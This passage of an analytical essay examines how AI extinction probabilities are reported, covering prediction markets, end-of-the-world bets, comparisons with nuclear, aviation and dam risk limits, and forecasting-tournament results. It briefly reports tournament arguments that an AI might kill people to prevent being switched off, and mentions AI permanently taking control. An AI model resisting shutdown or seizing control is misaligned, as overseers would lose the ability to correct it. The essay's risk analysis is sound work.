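People do buy "yes" on extinction, perhaps for fun, to make a point, or in the hope of selling at a higher price after alarming news. Buying in the hope of reselling could make price changes somewhat informative, but those buyers need to find a later buyer, and whoever holds the contract at the end gets nothing. The price therefore partly reflects traders' guesses about what others will pay.

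The Cosmos Institute essay *Not Even Wrong* objects that a bookmaker with bad odds loses money, but "there is no market to punish a mispriced P(doom)" and no date on which anyone settles it. Markets on AI extinction do exist, with settlement dates, but the objection still applies to them because traders lose money only if they set the risk too high. A trader who puts the risk at zero collects if humanity survives and never faces a loss if it doesn't.

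### Real money, play money and no money

Three kinds of website publish such figures, and people often call them all prediction markets. On Polymarket and Kalshi, traders use real money, and Asterisk (2026) reports that monthly volume on such sites is in the billions of dollars. Manifold uses a play currency called mana. AI Impacts explains that users can buy mana and donate it to charity but can't withdraw it. Metaculus has no trading. Its users submit probabilities, earn scores for accuracy, and see a combined "community prediction".

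Real-money contracts on AI extinction are hard to find, and there may be none. The nearest case is a Polymarket question about when a nuclear weapon would next detonate. *Everything is gambling now*, a news roundup that quotes 404 Media, says the question drew close to a million dollars in trades within a few hours in 2026 before Polymarket removed it. The contract could have paid out, because most people would survive a single detonation, but Polymarket was unwilling to keep hosting it.

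In June 2026, the tracking site Accrue showed one of Manifold's many AI extinction questions, *Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100*, at 14% with 814 traders. It gave the trading volume as "$4.2M", although the traders were using mana, Manifold's play money. A reader would naturally conclude that the 14% came from millions of dollars in real-money trading.

Play-money markets have the same problem, but the ceiling is calculated differently. Mana tied up in an extinction question can't be used on other questions, where a skilled trader might earn a higher return than any bank pays. If that trader can earn 20% a year, the ceiling for a four-year question is about 52%. The ceiling doesn't apply to traders who don't care much about their balance, and the price they set is more like a poll in which people with more mana get more votes.

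Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, so they lose no interest while waiting for a question to resolve. The missing payout remains a problem in a weaker form, since nobody receives a score after extinction. A forecaster who cares only about scoring well does best by answering as close to zero as the site allows. Many probably give their real estimates, but the scoring doesn't encourage them to.

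The exact wording also varies. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024) would count a disaster with a few thousand survivors. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers extinction from any cause. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) is conditional on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas.

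| Site | Event | Deadline | Value | Date of value | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | AI wipes out humanity | 2100 | 14% | June 2026 | 814 |
| Metaculus | AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 2100 | 2% | October 2025 | 76 |
| Metaculus | Humans go extinct from any cause | 2100 | 1% | November 2025 | About 1,800 |
| Metaculus | Humans are extinct | Five years after AGI | 2% | October 2025 | 142 |

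We can infer very little about how much Manifold's and Metaculus' users disagree from the gap between their estimates of 14% and 2% for the same century. Metaculus' event, a fall below 5,000 people, is slightly broader than Manifold's, so anyone who accepts the 14% must give Metaculus' event at least 14% too. But different users produced the two numbers, and profit-seeking traders have almost no reason to correct Manifold's when they would have to wait more than 70 years.

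The reported risk also depends on whether a journalist quotes the median or the mean. In January 2025, the Metaculus question about 5,000 people had 44 forecasters, with a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. A few months earlier, the Metaculus question about the five years after AGI had a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. A minority must have given very high answers in both cases, which made the mean about 19 times the median on the first question and 13 times on the second.

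The Metaculus figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. If humans have a 2% chance of being extinct five years after AGI, the chance of extinction by 2100 should be at least 2% times the chance that AGI arrives by 2095. That is consistent with the 1% figure for extinction from any cause only if AGI has no more than about an even chance of arriving by 2095. Rounding could explain much of a gap this small.

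A commenter on one of Manifold's extinction questions found a larger gap. They multiplied five Metaculus forecasts, from the arrival of an early form of AGI to the chance that humanity dies out after losing 95% of its members, and got a 3.6% chance of extinction through AI by about 2030. Metaculus' direct forecast of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1.4% at the time. The five forecasts don't fit together exactly, and the commenter thought the true product would be higher because the events tend to occur together. Still, Metaculus' forecasts seemed to imply a higher risk for a narrower event in a shorter period.

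### Prices beside experts' figures

Few published sources compare these prices with experts' estimates of AI catastrophe. "Here's how AI could kill us all", published by Axios on 9 September 2026, has "Prediction markets" among its keywords, but the odds it lists are all individuals' estimates rather than market prices.

The article's chart comes from the Delphi survey of 272 experts, in which financial losses alone could count as catastrophic harm, so the chart has little to do with the headline. Readers who found the article through its keyword might also mistake the percentages for market prices.

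The Manifold commenter made a better comparison. To check the product of the five forecasts, the commenter compared Metaculus' 1.4% for extinction by 2100 with a range of 1–6% from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and domain experts estimated such risks. Both estimates are for the same event and deadline, which is rare for figures of this kind. But the 1.4% is not a market price, and a reader who called it one would probably think that someone had risked money on it.

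In the same discussion, the commenter wasn't surprised that a Manifold question about extinction from any cause by 2030 had a lower probability than a similar one about AI alone, although extinction by AI is only one way humanity could die out. The commenter suggested that people tend to find a specific story more convincing than a general one, and that a market's usual incentives work badly for extinction.

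### Bets paid in advance

Someone who bets on extinction can't collect after it happens, so the other side can pay first. The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) announced a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030.

The bet amounts to a loan that the borrower needn't repay if the world ends. Suppose the lender gets back R for each unit lent after T years, and money otherwise grows at a rate r. If p is the probability that the world ends first, the average repayment is (1 − p) × R. The loan breaks even when this equals (1 + r)ᵀ, so:

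p = 1 − (1 + r)ᵀ / R

In Caplan's bet, R is 2 and T is about 13 years. Because the repayment rises with inflation, r must be a real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan announced a second bet on what he calls the same terms. He paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. Both bets double Caplan's money if the world survives, but the second runs for less than four years, which changes the implied probability considerably.

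| Real interest rate | Implied probability, 2017 bet (13 years) | Implied probability, 2026 bet (4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | About 0% | 38% |

At a real interest rate of 4%, Yudkowsky's bet of $100 now for $200 later would be worth taking for anyone who put the chance of the world ending by 2030 above 17%. A reader who saw only the two amounts might conclude that he put it at 50% or more. The same rate gives a threshold of 42% for Colbourn's bet, which is higher only because the loan is shorter. The increase isn't a sign that either side became more worried between 2017 and 2026.

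Even these numbers are break-even points, not estimates. Someone who borrows purely for gain must think the probability is higher than the one in the table, but their estimate could be anywhere from just above it to nearly 100%. According to the bet's terms, which Caplan reproduces in full in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky was also trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to help save the world. At the time, Caplan had never lost a public bet.

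The lender's side reveals even less. Caplan described the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030 anyway. He would have accepted the same odds for the end of the world from any cause, because in every case he would be unable to collect and his savings would be useless to him. A lender who was quite afraid of AI could reason the same way, so the evidence that Caplan dismisses the danger is his own statements, not his willingness to lend.

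The outcome definition is also narrow. If biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", Caplan wins, even if AI has permanently taken control of their future. Someone who thinks permanent disempowerment is likely and extinction unlikely should therefore refuse Yudkowsky's side. The lender has to trust the borrower to pay years later, and the terms make Yudkowsky's heirs responsible if they inherit more than $200 from him.

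A separate bet shows how an agreed event can replace two estimates that aren't comparable. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027* quotes Colbourn as saying that AGI was zero to five years away and that doom was about 90% likely if it arrived. His opponent put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. Colbourn's 90% is conditional on AGI and has no deadline, while his opponent's figure is an unconditional annual risk. The bet set a common outcome and date but not a common probability.

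Such bets remain rare. Caplan wrote in 2026 that before Colbourn, only Yudkowsky had tried to make this bet with him. He argued that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow heavily and enjoy their final years, and said he had never met a pessimist who claimed to do so. But someone who gives extinction by 2030 a 40% chance still has, by their own estimate, a 60% chance of having to repay everything with interest, so they could be very worried and still refuse to run up debts.

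### Questions that leave traders alive

Another fix is to ask about a disaster that most traders would survive, because those who bet on it could collect if society still functioned. In March 2025, Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which counts only deaths within a three-month span, stood at 5%, with seven traders.

A commenter under the question, apparently Yudkowsky, argued that in most cases where AI kills at least half a billion people, it kills everyone. Traders can be paid only in the remaining cases, where that many people die "without disrupting Manifold settlement". The question's wording covers extinction, but a trader hoping for a payout has no reason to include it in the price. Someone who expects AI either to be harmless or to kill everyone could consistently assign a near-zero probability to the cases that pay out.

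Traders are more likely to be paid when a market covers a smaller disaster, but its price is weaker evidence about extinction. In February 2026, Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* split 100% among several dates, giving cumulative probabilities of 3% by 2030, 36% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with 22% for "never". Only eight people had traded, and the market excludes incidents whose risks the operators knew about and ignored. Converting the 78% into a probability of extinction would require the chance that a disaster of this size goes on to kill everyone, which a market can't price.

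Manifold also has a question on AI extinction by 2030 that cancels all bets in 2027. Until then, a trader can hold a larger balance if the price moves the right way, so betting "yes" can bring some advantage while people are alive. In September 2024, the related questions on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2030?* included this version at 12% and the ordinary one at 7%. This is the direction one would expect if the ordinary price is held down because nobody could collect a "yes" payout after extinction. But the two questions may also have attracted different traders, and the version with the cancellation rewards predicting the price rather than estimating the risk.

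By January 2025 the price on the ordinary question had fallen to 4%, according to the related questions on Manifold's *Public opinion, late 2025*. The deadline was only about four months closer, far too little to explain a drop of almost half. Some traders may have become less worried, but a few people selling could also have lowered the price.

Other questions resolve on experts' opinions about extinction risk rather than on extinction itself. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* stood at 38% with 17 traders. Its creator plans to poll experts in 2100 on how likely it should have looked in 2023 that smarter-than-human AI would cause extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. Traders still alive then can collect, but all the experts will come from a world that survived, so they may underestimate how great the danger was.

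Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* resolves much sooner. It resolves YES if the median answer to AI Impacts' general question about high-level machine intelligence is above 5% in the next survey, and it stood at 69% in May 2026. This price can work as intended because traders will be alive when the market resolves. But the 69% is the chance that the median exceeds 5%, and a reader who skims the title could easily mistake it for the chance of an extremely bad outcome.

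## Estimates of catastrophe set against limits on acceptable risk

To show how dangerous AI is, writers often compare researchers' estimates of catastrophe with the risks that other industries accept. They usually say that researchers give a 10% chance of catastrophe, while a nuclear reactor is allowed only a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident, so AI is 100,000 times too dangerous. The factor of 100,000 is wrong because the reactor limit covers one reactor for one year, while the 10% covers a decade, a century or no stated period. Anyone who accepts the 10% should still conclude that AI is far above the limit.

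### How regulators set a risk budget

Regulators set a risk budget, or limit on acceptable risk, by weighing a danger against other dangers, benefits and costs. American reactors had no numerical limit at first. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that nobody had a method for calculating the risk from ordinary reactors until 1975. In 1976, an advisory committee proposed limiting the chance of a serious accident, meaning one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner, to one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

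In 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the committee drew up a fuller set of trial limits. These limits kept the risk to people living nearest a reactor well below the sum of their other risks, and below the risk from coal, the main competing source of electricity. Pollution from a coal plant that generated 10 billion kilowatt-hours would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant generating the same amount should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths, and preferably fewer than 2. It also suggested spending up to $1 million on extra safety measures for each such death prevented. The NRC's history describes choosing such numbers as a "predominantly social and political task".

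People often confuse two of the goals that followed. The goal for core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt, is one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The NRC (1997) traces this goal to a letter that the same committee sent in 1987. The NRC proposed a guideline of less than one in a million per reactor-year for a large release of radioactive material into the environment.

Neither event necessarily causes mass death. The Three Mile Island accident melted about half of a reactor's core, but most studies have found no detectable effect on the health of people nearby. The NRC meant its safety goals to guide regulations in general, "not to make specific licensing decisions", so a reactor that misses a goal doesn't automatically have to close.

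Aviation regulators set risk limits per flight hour instead of per year. For large airliners, American and European guidance limits the probability of each failure condition that would normally destroy the aircraft to about one in a billion per flight hour. The guidance assumes about a hundred such conditions, so the combined limit is about one in ten million per flight hour. These limits cover failures of the aircraft's systems, not every possible cause of a crash.

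### Planes, reactors and the first atomic bomb

The aircraft analogy spread with the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction. In 2023 Tristan Harris asked audiences whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave a 10% chance that everyone on board would die. After Hubinger's post in September 2026, Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety warning them before takeoff of "a one-in-10 chance the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe". This version fits Hubinger's view better because he was worried about future models.

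Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has compared estimates of AI catastrophe with actual limits on acceptable risk. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) lists estimates of 10% from Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei, all without a deadline, and then quotes Russell. He reasons that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

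In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Russell asked AI companies for proof that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". Instead, he wrote, the companies themselves concede a possible risk of 10%, 20% or "even one in three". Euronews (2025) repeated the comparison. Of these figures, only one in a hundred million is annual. It is 100 times stricter than the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guideline for a large radioactive release and 10,000 times stricter than its goal for core damage.

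Max Tegmark prefers to compare AI risk with the risk of the first nuclear test, in 1945. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The physicist Arthur Compton had put the chance of the bomb setting off a runaway reaction at less than one in three million. The writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, gave the number as three in a million and described it as the highest chance he would accept, which makes it a limit rather than an estimate.

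Tegmark's two numbers can be compared without converting them to yearly risks, because each applies to a single event, either one test or the creation of one kind of AI. But his 90% assumes that somebody builds such an AI, so it isn't the overall chance of a catastrophe.

### Converting to an annual hazard

An estimate for a longer period has to become an annual hazard before anyone can compare it with an annual limit. If the hazard h is the same every year, the chance of getting through T years without a catastrophe is (1 − h)ᵀ. A probability P for the whole period therefore gives:

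h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years is equivalent to a constant annual risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/10) = 0.0105, or 1.05%. That is about 10,500 times a limit of one in a million a year. Dividing the ten-year figure by the annual limit would wrongly give 100,000. A 5% chance over a century is equivalent to about 0.05% a year, which is about 510 times the limit.

| Estimate | Period | Annual hazard | Multiple of the limit, uncorrected | Multiple of the limit, corrected |
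|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 1.05% | 100,000 | 10,500 |
| 10% | 100 years | 0.105% | 100,000 | 1,050 |
| 5% | 100 years | 0.051% | 50,000 | 510 |
| 2% | 24.5 years | 0.082% | 20,000 | 820 |

The last row is the median LEAP expert's mid-2026 estimate of the probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. This estimate is much lower, but it is still hundreds of times the limit.

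The table also shows why the figures Whitworth lists don't give an exact multiple of the limit. A 10% chance could be 10,500 or 1,050 times the limit, depending on the deadline, and none of the three men gave a deadline.

Dividing 10% by Russell's limits gives a multiple of 10 million to 100 million, but he gives 100,000 to a million. His multiple fits an annual risk of 0.1%, roughly equivalent to a 10% chance over a century. He may have made that conversion without mentioning it, or the match may be a coincidence. If the 10% covers only ten years, the right multiple is about 1 million to 10 million, and he understated how far the risk exceeds his limits.

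### When a constant hazard is a poor assumption

Assuming a constant hazard is reasonable for a danger that is about the same every year, such as an earthquake damaging a reactor, but it is a poor assumption for someone who thinks present AI is fairly safe and superintelligence is not. Suppose that person expects no danger for eight years and then a 5.1% risk in each of the next two. The total risk over ten years is also 10%, but AI would be within the limit for eight years and then exceed it by a factor of about 51,000.

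The choice of deadline can also distort the result. Someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe, all of it in 2035, could truthfully say "10% by 2036" or "10% by 2126". Spreading the risk evenly over the years to the deadline gives an annual risk of about 1% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, although the belief is the same.

Multiplying the annual limit by the number of years avoids assuming that the danger is spread evenly over time. A limit of one in a million a year allows a total risk of about one in 100,000 over ten years, and a 10% chance of catastrophe in that period exceeds this by a factor of 10,000. The comparison still requires a deadline, and a distant deadline makes a brief danger look milder.

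### The frameworks behind "intolerable"

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts, makes a more formal version of the comparison. It claims that "many risk-governance frameworks" would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would probably make mitigation mandatory. The study's conclusion changes "many" to "most". IDM repeated the claim without naming a framework.

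The study cites two sources, both about American dams. One is *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) by the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency responsible for 360 hazardous dams and dikes in the western United States. The other is an account of the tolerable risk guidelines that the Army Corps of Engineers uses.

The Bureau of Reclamation's basic guideline is a one-in-10,000 chance of failure per year for each facility. If a failure would kill more than ten people, the guideline tightens in proportion, to one in 100,000 for 100 deaths. It goes no lower than one in a million, because the agency thinks spending more to prevent such an unlikely failure would usually bring too little benefit.

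A 10% chance over five years is an annual hazard of about 2.1%. That is 210 times the basic guideline and 21,000 times the strictest one, so the Delphi study is right that its figures are far above these limits.

But the study makes the dam guidelines sound broader and more automatic than they are. The Bureau of Reclamation says it makes no claim about how much risk society should accept. Its engineers can leave a dam above the line if they have a well-founded case. When they have little confidence in an estimate, they should first study the risk further. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022) includes the question of whether society is willing to live with a risk to get a dam's benefits.

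The events also differ. The dam guidelines count deaths, but in the Delphi study a $100 billion loss could count as catastrophic even if nobody died. The researchers call 10% a "descriptive reference level" for comparing the 24 risks, "not an objective threshold".

### One facility and the whole world

Even when the figures cover the same number of years, they differ in scale. The NRC's limits are for one reactor, and the world has roughly 400. If each reactor exactly met the limits, we should expect core damage somewhere about every 25 years and a large release about every 2,500 years, which is a probability of 0.04% a year for a large release. A 10% chance of AI catastrophe over ten years, converted to an annual probability, is only about 26 times that.

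The aircraft analogy depends just as heavily on the length of the flight. An airliner at the limit of one in ten million per hour would have a one in two million chance of being lost to a system failure on a five-hour flight. A 10% risk is 200,000 times higher. But Russell told Whitworth that with AI the whole world would board a plane that takes off and never lands. If the same airliner stayed in the air for ten years, the chance would be about 0.9%, and 10% would be only about 11 times higher.

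The number of people at risk, however, could justify a stricter limit. If the Bureau of Reclamation's guideline kept tightening in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths would be about one in 8 trillion a year. Russell's one in a billion is looser than that, but stricter than the agency's actual guideline, which stops tightening at one in a million. Nobody designed the dam or reactor limits for human extinction, so extending them that far requires a judgment about how much worse extinction would be.

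Comparing risks to one person avoids both problems, at least for extinction. The Bureau of Reclamation justifies its basic guideline by comparing it with an average American's chance of dying in a given year, which it puts at about 0.9%. The guideline is 90 times lower, so living below a dam that meets it adds little to a person's risk. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years would add about 1.05 percentage points a year to everyone's risk of death, more than doubling the average American's. That added risk is about 105 times the dam guideline, and the gap is wider still because many people would survive a dam failure.

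Even after these corrections, the estimates are tens to many thousands of times higher than the limit, depending on the comparison. But because the NRC's one in a million is a limit rather than a forecast, it isn't evidence that researchers who say 10% are exaggerating.

The plane analogy also leaves out what passengers gain by boarding and what happens to them if they don't. Someone who thinks AI will prevent many deaths might accept a higher risk from it than the NRC accepts from a reactor, since coal and other power sources can replace a reactor. But passengers can refuse to board, and Russell objects that people who hurry AI along are risking everyone's life "without asking us".

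### Limits without failure data

A common objection is that industrial limits rest on records of actual failures, while nobody has seen AI cause a catastrophe on this scale. Regulators can check a reactor's estimated risk against how often its pumps and valves have failed. The Delphi study acknowledges that, without historical rates, probabilities for dangers such as misalignment are especially hard to check. An estimate of 10% may mostly express how unsure a researcher is, so dividing it by a limit makes the result look more precise than it is.

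This objection is strong against an exact multiple, but it overstates how solid industrial estimates are. The Bureau of Reclamation generally gets its probabilities from experts, who break a possible dam failure into steps, for instance water seeping under the dam, washing soil away and finally breaching it, and estimate the probability of each step given the ones before. Its estimates of deaths rely on only about 60 past floods, none of which quickly submerged a very large city. These experts still have an advantage over AI researchers, because dams have failed before and the physics of each step is fairly well understood.

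The usual reply is that missing data calls for more caution. A manufacturer could not expect permission to carry passengers on a new aircraft if nobody knew how often it would crash. This is a good argument for requiring the makers of a technology to show that it is safe, but it doesn't make a high estimate more accurate. The Bureau of Reclamation advises its engineers to use reasonable best estimates with wide ranges instead of building caution into the estimates.

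The size of the gap supports the case for caution. An estimate of 10% over ten years would have to be about 10,000 times too high for the true risk to fall within a limit of one in a million a year. An error that large is unusual but possible, since the answers Karger and colleagues got from college graduates varied even more with the wording of the question.

It is also hard to prove that a risk falls below a very low limit. The NRC's advisory committee split its limits between preventing and containing a meltdown, partly because it doubted that anybody could demonstrate with great confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Proving that the risk of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million, as Russell asks, would be far harder. He could reply that companies unable to prove it shouldn't build the technology.

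### A limit for AI itself

Russell, Tegmark and the Delphi researchers all borrow their limits from other fields. AI developers' safety frameworks have mostly relied on capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A model that crosses a threshold requires stronger safeguards, but the thresholds don't specify what probability of catastrophe the developer considers acceptable, so readers can't compare them with the NRC's figure of one in a million.

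Russell told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", which would at least force them to say which events they mean. A limit on the risk of extinction would be different from one on the risk of a million deaths or a $100 billion loss.

Governments could set a numerical limit on risk before anyone can measure the risk well. In 1973, staff at the NRC's predecessor suggested a limit of one in a million per reactor-year, two years before a method existed for calculating whether a reactor met it. AI is at a similar stage. Jackson, Raman and colleagues write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that many regulatory proposals require assessments of AI's risks to society, but that rigorous quantitative methods are lacking. Until such methods exist, regulators would have no reliable way to check a developer's promise to stay below a numerical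 limit.

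## What the figures show when put on a common basis

Two people who give different figures for AI catastrophe may still agree. We can check by converting their figures to a common basis, with the same outcome, deadline and any conditions. The basis here is the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2050, with no condition attached. Most of the well-known figures set only an upper or a lower limit on that probability, and few of those limits conflict.

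### Eight figures converted

An estimate for a broader outcome or a later deadline sets an upper limit on the probability of extinction by a given date, and an estimate for extinction by an earlier date sets a lower limit. An estimate for a broader outcome by an earlier date sets neither, because correcting for the outcome lowers it and correcting for the date raises it.

If every member of a panel rates extinction as no more likely than the broader event, the panel's median for extinction also can't be higher than its median for the broader event.

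| Source and figure | Original question | Extinction from AI by 2050 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents in 2023, median 5% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI advances, no deadline | At most 5% | Their answers obey the rules of probability |
| LEAP experts in 2026, median 2% | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 | At most 2% | Their answers obey the rules of probability |
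| Evan Hubinger, over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% | He had no unstated condition in mind |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 10% | AI kills everyone within a decade | At least 10% | He accepted the interviewer's deadline |
| Paul Christiano, 50% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | At most about 20% | If extinction comes, it comes within ten years of powerful AI |
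| Dario Amodei, 25% | Things go "really, really badly", no deadline | At most 25% | He had no unstated condition in mind |
| Geoffrey Irving, 50% | Outcome not given, if superintelligence is created | At most 10% or at most 45% | Superintelligence has a 20% or a 90% chance of arriving by 2050, and weaker AI adds no risk |
| Delphi experts, mean 21.5% | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030, without further safeguards | Cannot be converted | None would be enough |

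The Delphi figure can't be converted because its definition of catastrophic harm includes a $100 billion loss, which is far broader than extinction, and its deadline is 20 years too early. The "10–90%" attributed to Holden Karnofsky can't be converted either, because he never gave an estimate.

Market prices and risk budgets don't belong in the third column. Nobody could collect on a winning bet that everyone will die, so the price of that bet may be far from the probability any trader would assign. A risk budget is the amount of risk someone has decided to accept, which may differ from the amount they expect.

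### A gap that narrows and a gap that remains

Two upper limits cannot conflict, because both people might put the true figure near zero. Two estimates conflict only if one person's lower limit is above the other's upper limit. In the table, only Hubinger and Hinton have lower limits.

Christiano's 50% is 25 times the LEAP experts' 2%, but the breakdown behind his 50% gives only a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI. His probability of extinction within those ten years can't be higher than 20% and could be much lower, since a disaster that kills most people may leave survivors. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* lists 20% as Christiano's probability of extinction, which presents the upper limit as an estimate.

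Christiano's and LEAP's estimates are more closely comparable on mass death, which both cover. LEAP's rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, resembles Christiano's condition that AI makes human labor obsolete. In that scenario, the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Christiano's 20% is four times as high, but it includes 9 points for deaths without an AI takeover, such as in more destructive wars, while LEAP counts only catastrophes that AI directly causes. Without those 9 points, his figure is 11%, about twice the experts'. His estimate is therefore roughly two to four times theirs rather than 25 times, though he still seems more worried than they are, especially as he was estimating a deadlier event.

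No such adjustment reconciles Hubinger's figure with the median LEAP expert's forecast. Hubinger's figure of over 10% is at least five times the highest probability of extinction by 2050 that is consistent with that forecast.

The true gap is probably larger, because extinction is much harder to bring about than the death of a tenth of humanity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people estimated both events. Hadshar and the institute report that the median AI expert gave 5% to the broader event by 2050 and 1.1% to extinction. If LEAP's experts lowered their 2% in the same proportion, it would become about 0.4%, and Hubinger's figure would be more than 20 times as high. That is only a guess, because more than half of the experts in an earlier LEAP survey were economists or policy staff, who may think differently about how likely a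 catastrophe is to end in extinction.

Hubinger's figure is also above the 5% limit from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but the median answer to the same question rose to 10% in December 2024, and about a quarter of the respondents to that year's extinction questions gave at least 25%. His view could therefore be fairly common among the researchers AI Impacts surveys, though this is uncertain because their answers also cover permanent disempowerment.

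### Irving's 50% and other people's forecasts

Irving's 50% is conditional on somebody creating superintelligence. To remove the condition, we multiply by the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2050. A 20% chance gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, and a 90% chance gives 45%. Both results are upper limits on the probability of extinction by 2050, because Irving didn't specify an outcome or a deadline.

Irving might give a figure close to 45% for his unspecified outcome, since he expects superintelligence in two or three years. The 10% doesn't reflect anyone's belief, because Irving thinks superintelligence is more than 20% likely by 2050, and a forecaster who puts it at 20% may also think it would be much safer than Irving expects.

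After the tournament, the institute asked 78 of the superforecasters how likely human extinction by 2100 would be if AGI had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or AI that transforms the world about as much. Their median answer was 1%. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100, without that condition, was 0.225%. If practically all of the risk comes from AGI, these two medians imply that they gave AGI about a 22% chance of arriving by 2070 (0.225 / 1).

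Multiplying that 22% by Irving's 50% gives about 11%, about 50 times the superforecasters' own estimate. That factor is approximate, because the two questions defined extinction differently and a ratio of medians may not match any individual's ratio. But the product is far too high, because people who doubted that AGI would arrive soon also doubted that it would kill everyone.

### Forecasters who answered the same question

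Two medians from the tournament need no conversion. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humans within a five-year period.

| Median forecast, October 2022 | People who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
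|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The threshold of 5,000 people is close to literal extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive the blasts of a nuclear war, and that even the worst pandemic might miss an uncontacted tribe. The participants rated AI as the most likely cause of extinction, perhaps because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

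The two groups clearly disagreed, but the size of the gap depends on the outcome and year being compared. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. For a catastrophe by 2100, it was less than 6 times the superforecasters'. A journalist could therefore accurately report either a 200-fold or a roughly sixfold disagreement between the same people.

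In 2026, the institute asked LEAP's panels about a nearly identical catastrophe. The superforecasters' median for 2050 had barely changed, from 0.73% to 0.88%, while the experts' had fallen from 5% to 2%. The experts' lower figure does not show that they had become less worried, because the tournament's figure came from AI experts alone and LEAP's panel is much broader. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 rose tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, although far less time remained. If the two groups of superforecasters are similar, this suggests that superforecasters had become more concerned about the next few years.

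### What months of debate changed

From June to October 2022, 169 tournament participants made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers, first alone and then in teams, and wrote down their reasons. They could win money for persuasive arguments. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, the institute also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring.

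Superforecasters and experts argued about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill everyone. Skeptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little by pursuing them. Worried participants replied that an AI might want to prevent people from switching it off, or might use up resources that people need. The tournament's report concludes that hardly anyone changed their mind, even among the most active participants.

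The experts' and superforecasters' estimates may differ partly because of who took part. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* reports that 42% of the domain experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People may have come to the tournament with their views already formed. The experts may also have attended those meetups because they had good reasons to worry.

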